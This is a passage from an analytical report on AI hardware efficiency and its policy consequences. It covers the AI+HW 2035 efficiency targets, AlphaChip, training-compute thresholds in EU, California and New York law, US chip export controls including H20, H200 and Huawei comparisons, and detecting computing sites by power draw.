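The best-known target for the next decade comes from *AI+HW 2035*, which Chen and colleagues published in March 2026 after a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. Most of its 30 authors are at American universities, and others include researchers at Nvidia, Google, AMD, IBM and OpenAI. Some work for start-ups that would benefit from investment in new hardware, such as EnCharge AI, which develops analog chips. The paper calls for research funding and is not a plan that these companies have adopted.

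The authors predict a 100-fold improvement in AI efficiency within five years, with high confidence, and a 1,000-fold improvement within six to ten years, with moderate confidence. They divide the larger figure into three factors:

10 (algorithms and models) × 20 (better silicon and better use of it) × 5 (whole systems) = 1,000

A 1,000-fold gain in ten years means doubling every year. If chips improved by 40 per cent a year, they would contribute a factor of 29, and everything else would have to contribute a factor of about 35. If chips improved by only 3 to 13 times over the decade, everything else would have to contribute a factor of about 80 to 330.

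Better use of existing chips could fill some of the gap. The paper sets a goal of at least 60 per cent sustained utilisation, up from the 5 to 20 per cent it reports today, which would mean 3 to 12 times as much work per chip. The energy saving would be smaller, since chips draw less power when they are partly idle. If the saving were only twofold, silicon itself would have to become ten times as efficient to reach the full factor of 20. That is towards the top of the range that seems likely, but it doesn't require a new substrate. The paper predicts wider use of analog and optical computing only in six to ten years, after its 100-fold milestone.

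The algorithmic factor looks cautious. If the operations needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, they would fall by a factor of about 33,000 in ten years. But the paper measures progress in "intelligence per joule", meaning useful capability or task performance per unit of energy, which doesn't settle which tasks count. Better models alone could deliver a 1,000-fold gain on a fixed set of easy tasks, but that gain would be much more difficult to achieve on tasks that become harder as models improve.

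The 1,000-fold figure includes savings from doing fewer operations, so forecasters shouldn't put it into the identity that links power to operations. Without the algorithmic factor, the target is 100-fold. The US Department of Energy also aims for a 100-fold gain in microelectronics over the first decade of its 20-year goal, according to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*. A 100-fold gain in ten years is 58 per cent a year, well above the long-run trend for chips.

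### Three ways to invest

Buying more digital silicon is the obvious choice for a developer who needs capacity before about 2030. The chips can train and run almost any model, and engineers already know how to use them. But this strategy depends on a trend that will probably slow, and each new generation may then need more power and money for the same increase in compute.

Chen and colleagues favour designing models and hardware together. Programmers have already done this on existing GPUs with methods such as FlashAttention, which reorganises part of a transformer's calculation to reduce memory traffic. Co-design can start now and works on any substrate. But model developers wait for suitable chips while chip makers wait for suitable models, which Chen and colleagues call a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Companies that control both, as Google did with the TPU, have an advantage, but they also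 risk specialising too far in a design that falls out of use.

Aifer and colleagues argue for physics-based chips. Since such a chip runs only part of an algorithm well, they propose changing the algorithm so that this part makes up more of the computation. They also suggest starting with problems that GPUs handle poorly, such as simulations in which each step depends on the one before. These are sensible places to look for an early success, but an advantage there would be little evidence of an advantage on language models.

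Research costs little compared with electricity, which strengthens their case. Mody puts the cost of IBM's whole Josephson programme at about $250 million in 2016 prices. Electricity for Anthropic's New Carlisle site would cost about $4.8 billion over five years on the earlier figures. Allowing for inflation, a programme of IBM's size would pay for itself on average if it had a one-in-seven chance of halving that one bill. IBM's programme also produced about 90 patents and trained people who later worked on other chips.

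A funder can therefore reasonably support several substrates that will probably fail, but a developer would be unwise to design a $35 billion data centre around any of them. Robert Keyes, an IBM physicist, wrote after the cancellation that a technology's limits "must be discovered by expensive experience".

### AI-assisted chip design

AI could shorten the delay by helping engineers design chips. The best-documented attempt is AlphaChip, a Google system that learns by trial and error to place large blocks, such as memories, on a chip. Researchers dispute whether it beats older methods. Its creators, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), say in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Alphabet has used it for advanced chips across the company. They complain that a 2023 study critical of AlphaChip skipped the system's preliminary training and used only a twentieth of the intended number of processes to collect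 experience.

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) answers part of this complaint in a later revision by testing the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in August 2024. On a test design with 532 blocks, simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and keeps mostly the good ones, produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in a fraction of the computing time. AlphaChip may still work better on Google's private designs, but outsiders can't check this. Its use in real chips shows that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, which is weaker evidence than a fair comparison would provide.

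Placement is also only one stage of chip design. Chen and colleagues hope that AI will eventually help with every stage and make design cycles at least three times faster within ten years. If a chip takes two years to design and one to manufacture and test, tripling the speed of design would save 16 months. Silicon that improves by 40 per cent a year gets about 1.6 times better in that time.

A substrate that is eight years from volume production might need two such rounds of design. Saving 32 months would reduce the advantage it needs from 15 times to 6. But the same tools would also help GPU designers, and if they raised silicon's annual gain to 50 per cent, the new substrate would need an advantage of about 9 times instead of 6. AI tools would probably help specialised digital chips most, because engineers have accurate simulators and many past designs for them. Much of the delay for new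 substrates comes from materials, factories and software, and faster design doesn't remove that delay.

### Signs that should change a forecast

The most informative result would be an independent test of a complete system running a language model with tens of billions of parameters, under the conditions set out earlier for EUCLYD's rack. A forecaster could then replace the claimed advantage in the calculation with a measured one. For training, the equivalent would be a run of at least a trillion tokens that ends with the same loss as a GPU run, since some problems may not appear in shorter runs.

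A firm order for tens of thousands of chips, with delivery dates and a factory committed to making them, would shorten the expected delay. Cutting the delay from eight years to three reduces the advantage needed from 15 times to 2.7 times. Investment rounds, letters of intent and small test chips are much weaker evidence, because IBM's programme had generous funding and working circuits for years before it ended.

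Slower progress in silicon would also help new substrates. If two successive generations of GPUs improved by only about 13 per cent a year at a fixed number format, a substrate eight years away would need less than a threefold advantage. But Aifer and colleagues predicted in July 2025 that demonstrations outperforming standard hardware would multiply within two years. If none has appeared on a useful AI task by late 2027, forecasters should assume a longer delay.

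Even a successful chip would take time to affect total compute. If it began with 1 per cent of accelerator sales and doubled its share every year, it would take five years to reach about a third.

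## Legal thresholds counted in operations

Several laws place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of operations to train. More efficient hardware doesn't change how many operations a model needs, so the same models stay covered. But it makes the threshold cheaper to reach, so more developers cross it. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

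### Why governments regulate compute

People can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models, which makes them hard to control. Chips are physical and come from a few suppliers, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can therefore use chips to see who is developing advanced AI, to influence which systems developers build, and to enforce rules. A legal threshold mainly helps with the first, by picking out only a few developers for closer attention. Developers can also estimate a model's training compute before there is a model to test.

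The same paper lists several factors that weaken the approach, including progress in algorithms and hardware, small specialised models with dangerous capabilities, and the incentive to evade controls. It recommends exempting small-scale computing and reviewing the controlled technologies periodically.

### The thresholds in law

The EU, California and New York have all set thresholds for training compute.

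| Law | Threshold | Operations counted | Revenue condition | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Floating-point | None | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Integer or floating-point | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Integer or floating-point | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | January 2027 |

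Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission uses a much lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup>, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission first proposed 10<sup>22</sup> and raised it after a consultation.

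The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Large developers of these models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all developers of these models must report critical safety incidents. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

The original version of New York's law, signed in December 2025, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also defined large developers by their spending on compute, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that an amendment was signed on 27 March 2026. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, uses California's wording for the threshold and California's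 revenue test.

Article 3 of the EU Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, this definition excludes integer arithmetic, which both American state laws include. The Act describes floating-point numbers as typically having a fixed precision but doesn't specify a number of bits. Neither state law defines an operation any further.

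The laws also differ in which operations they count. California and New York count the original training run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes. The EU also counts operations used to generate artificial training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. When a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, or trained to imitate it, the smaller model's total must include the larger model's total under the EU guidelines, according to Technology's Legal Edge. Without such a rule, a developer could train a very large model, distil it, and report only the operations used for distillation.

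### A hardware gain and an algorithmic gain

Under the assumptions used earlier for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, reaching the EU threshold in 100 days takes about 2,950 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and a site that draws 5.2 megawatts. With GB200s in 8-bit arithmetic, it takes about 530 GPUs, which would fit in eight racks, and a site that draws 1.5 megawatts.

The cost of reaching the threshold falls as well. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, so at 40 per cent utilisation it performs 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost about $14 million, and $5 million buys only 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If operations per dollar doubled every two years, $5 million would be enough to reach the threshold after about three years. At the recent growth rate of 49 per cent a year, it would take about two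 and a half.

A chip that was ten times as energy-efficient but sold at the same price would cut the $14 million cost by only about a tenth, so few additional developers would cross the threshold.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2025. If algorithmic gains keep halving the operations needed for a given level of performance every eight months, an equally capable model will need fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> after about 19 months, in early 2027, and fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> after 45 months. With the 5-to-14-month range for the halving time, falling below 10<sup>26</sup> could take 12 to 33 months.

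The next table shows what happens to a model of Grok 4's size after a tenfold gain of each kind, using the same rental price. The last column applies New York's original test, which combined operations with cost.

| | Operations | Cost | Above 10<sup>25</sup> (EU) | Above 10<sup>26</sup> (California) | Meets New York's original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $690 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
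| Each operation costs a tenth as much | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $69 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model needs a tenth as many operations | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $69 million | Yes | No | No |

Both gains save the developer the same amount of money, but only the algorithmic gain puts the model outside the scope of California's law. Extra inference can also make a model more capable without adding to the number of operations used to train it.

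### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

Pilz and colleagues' model of compute efficiency helps explain how these gains affect the spread of capabilities. Suppose a capability appears once an AI model's performance passes a certain level. The biggest spender reaches that level first. As efficiency improves, a mid-sized company and eventually an individual can reach it too (the access effect), but by then the biggest spender has a more capable model (the performance effect).

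If one developer spends *r* times as much as another and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the smaller developer reaches the same performance after a delay of

**delay in years = ln *r* ÷ ln *g***

In the paper's trends, price performance doubles every two years and the operations needed for a fixed result halve every nine months, which gives *g* ≈ 3.6. A developer with a twentieth of the leader's budget would then be about 2.4 years behind, and one with a thousandth about 5.4 years. The nine-month trend comes from image classification, so these delays are only illustrative for language models.

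The basic model has four main premises:

- More compute gives better performance, provided there is enough data.
- Each developer's budget stays the same.
- Everyone benefits equally from gains in efficiency.
- Developers can use only the models they train themselves.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will probably be the first to build models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons. Others will follow, so governments have limited time to prepare. They could require the leading developers to test their models and share the results, and could use the most advanced models for defence, such as finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Such defence may not work in biology, where a better model might not quickly find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker one.

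The conclusion supports thresholds that cover only the largest training runs, at least for a while. But Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the premises often fail. Leaders' budgets have grown quickly, which lengthens the delay before smaller developers catch up. A developer that starts with a twentieth of the leader's budget would match a capability about 2.4 years after the leader if both budgets stayed flat. If the leader's spending grew 3.5-fold a year while the smaller developer's stayed flat, the delay for a capability that the leader reached two years from now would be about 4.3 years. Leading companies also keep many algorithmic advances secret and design their own chips, so competitors don't get every efficiency gain.

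Other exceptions shorten the delay. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can use the model without paying to train it, and the developer can't take it back. Theft of the parameters could have the same effect. Leading developers may also build a dangerous model first but fail to notice the danger before others do, because some capabilities are discovered only after release.

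The most serious objection to these thresholds is that they miss some specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10<sup>20</sup> operations to train, a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. Pilz and colleagues suggest that similar biological tools could be important in developing weapons. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover a huge number of harmless models, so governments need other rules for such tools.

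### Four-bit and 16-bit operations

All three laws appear to count a four-bit floating-point operation the same as a 16-bit one. This is roughly right for present training methods. By the earlier estimate, a model trained in four bits needs about 45 per cent more tokens to match one trained in 16 bits, so its training run counts for about 1.45 times as much towards the threshold.

One alternative is to weight each operation by its number of bits, as American export rules do when rating chip performance. A four-bit operation would then count as a quarter of a 16-bit one, and an equally good four-bit model would count for 0.36 times as much as its 16-bit equivalent. A developer that switched to four bits could stay within the threshold while training a model whose 16-bit equivalent would count for 2.8 times the limit. Weighting makes the count a less reliable guide to a model's capability,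 although it better reflects how much hardware the run used.

Equal counting is harder to apply to one-bit models. If parameters and inputs can only be +1 or −1, a processor can multiply 64 pairs with one logical instruction and add up the results with another, so a developer could report either 128 operations or two for the same calculation. Regulators could avoid this 64-fold difference by counting the multiplications and additions in the model's design, whatever instructions the chip uses.

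Precision also affects how regulators check a developer's training compute figure. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes two ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware and one from the number of parameters, and calls for standard methods. An inspector using the hardware method has to know the number format, because four-bit training steps run about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as 16-bit ones. An inspector who wrongly assumed 16-bit arithmetic would underestimate the total by about that factor.

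### Operations in analog, optical and thermodynamic hardware

An analog memory array with 256 rows and 256 columns performs 65,536 multiplications and as many additions in one pass, or 131,072 operations. It does this with voltages and currents, which are neither integers nor floating-point numbers. Only the 256 inputs and 256 outputs are digital. If a regulator counted only one operation for each input and output, a training run equivalent to 10<sup>26</sup> digital operations would count as about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, well below every systemic-risk or frontier threshold.

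The parameter method solves most of this problem. Analog and optical chips mostly run ordinary neural networks, so a regulator can count the operations that a digital chip would need for the same network. Lawmakers could write this rule into the definition of an operation. Neuromorphic chips are harder to handle because they skip some operations, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count those.

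Thermodynamic hardware doesn't have such an obvious digital equivalent. Extropic's proposed image generator would update its random bits about 8 × 250 × 4,900 = 9.8 million times for each image. Each bit has about 12 inputs to multiply and add, so simulating one update takes roughly 24 operations, and simulating a whole image takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>8</sup>. The conventional networks in Extropic's comparison need about 10<sup>6</sup> to 8 × 10<sup>7</sup> operations per image, judging by their calculated energy use. By this count, the thermodynamic computer would seem to do 3 to 200 times as much work for the same kind of image. The count is even more arbitrary for circuits that change continuously, because halving the simulation's time step doubles the number of operations.

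None of these machines is close to training a model that would cross a threshold, so the gap in the definitions has little practical effect today. In the EU, the Commission can already partly address the gap by designating a model as a systemic risk regardless of its operation count.

### Revising the threshold

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. In California, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department invited public comments until June 2026 through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

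Regular review seems clearly better than a permanent number, but whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on which models it is meant to cover. If the aim is to keep covering models as capable as today's, and the operations needed to train them halve every eight months, the threshold has to fall by a factor of 2.8 each year. Starting from 10<sup>26</sup>, it would reach 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three years. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the threshold has to rise fivefold each year and would reach 1.25 × 10<sup>28</sup> over the same period.

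California's law favours the second aim, since it calls for a definition that applies to models "at the frontier". Its opening findings state that models behind the frontier may also become dangerous and may need further legislation. Raising the threshold would spare small companies from rules meant for the largest, but it would also exempt models that lawmakers had considered risky a few years earlier.

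Lawmakers also disagree about who should change the thresholds. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state agency set the number of operations from 2027, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. An early draft of SB 53 gave the state's attorney general a similar power over the definition of a large developer, according to another Assembly analysis. The final law leaves the decision to the legislature, which is more accountable but may take longer to act.

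### Thresholds based on spending or revenue

*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, describes a Michigan bill that sets its threshold by spending instead of operations. The bill would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A spending threshold is easy to understand and protects academics and small start-ups.

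The disadvantage of a spending threshold is that cheaper hardware lets models fall below it, as the second row of the Grok 4 table shows. Spending also depends on whose prices the regulator uses, since a company that owns its chips may pay much less than one that rents them. New York's original bill dealt with this by valuing compute at average US cloud prices when training began. That makes spending comparable across companies, but it also allows more operations under the limit whenever cloud prices fall.

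Revenue is simpler to check and doesn't depend on the price of chips, but it isn't closely related to risk. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would escape the heaviest duties in California and New York, however large its model. A big company in another industry might be covered unintentionally. Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which uses the Chinese model Qwen. If the operations used to train the original model count, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service. If they don't, companies could avoid the law by fine-tuning powerful models that someone else trained. Lawfare suggests counting all the operations but narrowing the definition of a frontier developer.

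### Capability tests

A capability test is a more direct measure of what regulators care about than training compute. It would catch dangerous models trained with few operations and could exempt harmless ones trained with many. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the best option at present. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asks for an optional capability test alongside the compute threshold, though it also says that models quickly reach the top scores on existing tests and that there are no standard methods.

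A bigger difficulty is that nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer wouldn't know which rules applied until it had paid for the training. Tests can also miss capabilities that appear only with better prompts, added software or longer reasoning, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has little reason to look hard for them.

Regulators can get some of the benefits of both compute thresholds and capability tests by using compute to decide which models to test first. The EU system partly works this way. A developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations can contest the presumption that the model poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model after a warning from its scientific panel. But this rule doesn't require developers below the threshold to notify the Commission, so the panel may not learn what a smaller model can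 do until after its release.

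## Export controls and the detection of large computing sites

American export controls rate chips by speed, area and memory bandwidth, and set no limit on energy efficiency. A more efficient chip therefore doesn't weaken these controls unless it can be made without the factories and memory they restrict. Efficiency has a more direct effect on agreements that rely on finding large computing sites by their electricity use and heat.

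### How the United States rates a chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. It replaced the original criteria a year later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Federal Register (2025) defines the two main measures as

**total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

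**performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres**

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-adds, in trillions per second and without sparsity. The rate on the datasheet is usually 2 × MacTOPS. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them.

Nvidia's H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second in 16 bits, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It is twice as fast in 8 bits, so its TPP is the same. Its die covers 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 / 814 = 19.4.

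The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The density test stops sellers from replacing one large chip with several small, fast ones. A second category covers somewhat slower data-centre chips, such as those with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6.

The table compares five chips. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the speeds and bandwidths of the H200 and MI325X.

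| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 16-bit, 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 0.4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 1.4 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 35,200 | 8,000 | 2.2 |

The MI325X has a higher TPP than the H200 but is slightly less efficient. Efficiency can also rise while TPP falls. Halving a chip's clock speed and lowering its voltage by a fifth would cut the energy used per operation by about 36 per cent, but it would also halve TPP and performance density.

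Multiplying by bit length also removes most of the apparent gain from shorter number formats. The B200 is four times as fast in FP4 as in 16 bits, so its TPP is the same in both. Blackwell Ultra is six times as fast in FP4 as in 16 bits, which raises its TPP from about 40,000 to 60,000.

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a total processing performance (TPP) just below the export-control limit of 2,400. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100, so it can generate text for a single user about 20 per cent faster if the model fits on the chip. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China because of the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth.

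A rule in the Federal Register (2024) sets a separate limit for HBM sold on its own. Since the end of 2024, BIS has controlled HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package. An HBM3 stack delivers 819 gigabytes per second from about 110 square millimetres, or about 7.4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

### The rules in late 2026

Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. It previously presumed that it would refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both limits.

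The seller has to meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.
- The exports don't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- The total TPP of the exported chips is at most half the total that the seller has shipped to American customers for the same product.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the chips do not go to military users.
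- An independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment.

JD Supra reports that President Trump announced these sales, subject to a 25 per cent fee, in December 2025. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the government presumably collects the fee as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing.

Applicants must also report the chip's peak power consumption at its maximum TPP. The terms don't mention energy anywhere else. BIS sets no limit on power consumption, and the laboratory doesn't have to confirm the reported figure.

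Few H200s may reach China under this policy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped". Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Nvidia has since said it stopped selling licensed H200s. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills on chips, chip-making equipment and the tracking of exported chips to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

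The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, covers remote use of chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a foreign data centre won't give enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier has this knowledge, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. It also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,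 Thailand and Brazil.

The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). Running 16-bit calculations at 40 per cent utilisation, these chips could complete 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days and would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The limit is low enough to cover any serious attempt to train a frontier model on rented chips. More efficient chips wouldn't change the limit, because it depends on speed.

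### Replacing efficiency with electricity

A country with less efficient chips can do the same computing by using more chips and more power. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, the clearest example, joins 384 of the company's Ascend 910C accelerators with optical links, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs with copper. The system figures below come from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (SemiAnalysis, 2025), and the power figures are estimates. The last three rows apply these figures to a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and adding 40 per cent to the power for cooling and losses.

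| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak, FLOP/s | 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| System power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Efficiency, 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J | 0.54 | 1.24 |
| HBM capacity | 49 TB | 14 TB |
| Systems needed | 97 | 161 |
| Accelerators needed | 37,000 | 11,600 |
| Site power | 75 MW | 33 MW |

Huawei's system is faster than Nvidia's but uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. If Nvidia's rack draws 120 kilowatts, as other sources report, the ratio is 2.8.

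The extra electricity is affordable. Over 100 days, a difference of 43 megawatts comes to about 0.1 terawatt-hours, or $10 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. Even a million Ascend 910Cs would need only about 2 gigawatts.

Chip supply is a much tighter limit. Huawei needs 3.2 times as many accelerators for the same run, and each one contains two large processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the American ban, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. It expected CXMT, China's main DRAM manufacturer, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for another 250,000.

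A single developer with all 250,000 of those accelerators could still complete about 6.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. But Huawei has many customers, who also need chips for inference and experiments. The controls therefore seem to limit the number of large projects China can run at once more than its ability to run one.

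Using more, slower chips also leads to more failures. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 11,600 accelerators would stop about every four and a half hours, and one on 37,000 about every hour and a half. The chips would also spend more of their time communicating with each other, so Huawei's utilisation would probably be lower than Nvidia's.

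Huawei's plans suggest that manufacturing is still holding it back. The Ascend 950, announced in September 2025 for release in 2026, performs 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, compared with 12,480 for the 910C. Huawei intends to compensate with larger systems of up to 8,192 chips, and says it has developed its own HBM.

If American chips became twice as efficient, developers short of power could run twice as many of them, but China would gain little from a design that was equally efficient but no faster. It would gain much more from chips that needed less HBM or less advanced manufacturing. Imports also matter more to China than efficiency. If the 879,000 chips that BIS approved were all H200s, they would provide about 4.5 times the peak computing power of the 250,000 Ascends.

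### Efficient chips without the restricted parts

Export controls work because few companies can supply the parts and machines needed to make advanced accelerators. TSMC makes most of the processors and does much of the packaging that joins them to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes 7-nanometre chips with older machines, at higher cost and probably with lower yields.

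A design that avoided these suppliers could weaken the controls even if it were no more efficient than a GPU. Two chips described earlier partly avoid those suppliers. Taalas makes its HC1 on a 6-nanometre process, EUCLYD makes its first chip on an 8-nanometre one, and neither chip uses HBM.

Both still come from advanced factories, which the American rules also cover. The manufacturer must presume that any logic chip made on a process of about 16 nanometres or below is a controlled data-centre chip. An approved or authorised designer can overcome this presumption by declaring the chip's TPP and density. Otherwise, the manufacturer or an approved packaging company can confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A chip as large as the HC1 would almost certainly exceed all of these limits,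 so its export would depend on who designed it.

The November 2026 rule left designers in China and some other countries with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. It also requires a licence worldwide when a factory ships a controlled chip for a designer who is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this affects Israeli designers too, unless they already have approval.

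The HC1's rating is close to the lower limits. At the claimed 17,000 tokens per second, it performs about 2.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. If the longer input to each multiplication has 8 bits, its TPP is about 2,200 and its density 2.7, just outside the controlled categories. With 16-bit inputs, they are 4,400 and 5.3, which would put it in the second category. The official rating uses the theoretical peak, which may be higher than the rate calculated here. The rating makes little difference to training in either case, because the HC1's parameters are fixed.

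EUCLYD's existing chip is more relevant because it is programmable. At 4.1 picojoules per multiply-add, it needs about three times as much energy as an H100. If everything else about the site stayed in proportion, a run that draws 52 megawatts on H100s would draw about 150. A country with plenty of electricity could supply that. The company's planned package would be far above the limit, since 8,000 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision gives a TPP of 128,000.

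Memory capacity is the greater obstacle to training without HBM. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 terabytes of memory during training, which would fill the HBM of 114 H200s. Storing the same data in on-chip SRAM would take 400 Cerebras WSE-2 wafers.

Ordinary DRAM is easier to obtain than HBM but slower. With memory that delivered 500 gigabytes per second, a chip with the H100's 8-bit speed would need to perform about 4,000 operations for each byte it read to run at full speed, which means using each parameter it read for roughly 2,000 tokens. Training batches are large enough for that, but the chip also has to store and reload intermediate results, so its utilisation would probably fall. Nobody has shown a frontier-scale training run on such hardware. For now, chips without HBM could replace controlled chips for some inference, which would free GPUs for training, but they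 are unlikely to replace many GPUs in training.

The American categories cover circuits with "one or more digital processing units", and an explanatory note lists in-memory processors among these units. But it is unclear how BIS would rate a chip that multiplies using analog currents or light. The DRAM limit in the H200 terms does not apply to SRAM, however fast it is.

### Detecting a site by its power and heat

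Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so its power supply and cooling equipment both indicate its size. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large sites partly from satellite images of their cooling equipment. As a whole site becomes more efficient, the same amount of computation needs proportionally less power and cooling, so these signs become weaker. The table assumes a 100-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the number at which the Californian and New York laws begin to apply.

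| Hardware | Site power |
|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit | 52 MW |
| GB200s, 8-bit | 15 MW |
| Chips 10 times as efficient as the H100, other computing equipment unchanged | 25 MW |
| Chips 100 times as efficient, other computing equipment unchanged | 22 MW |
| Whole site 10 times as efficient | 5 MW |
| Whole site 100 times as efficient | 0.5 MW |

According to the IEA, a conventional data centre draws about 10 to 25 megawatts. A 52-megawatt site is therefore unusual, but a 5-megawatt site is smaller than many ordinary ones, so its power draw would be weak evidence of its purpose. More efficient chips alone would not reduce the larger site's power draw that far, since it would still draw more than 20 megawatts.

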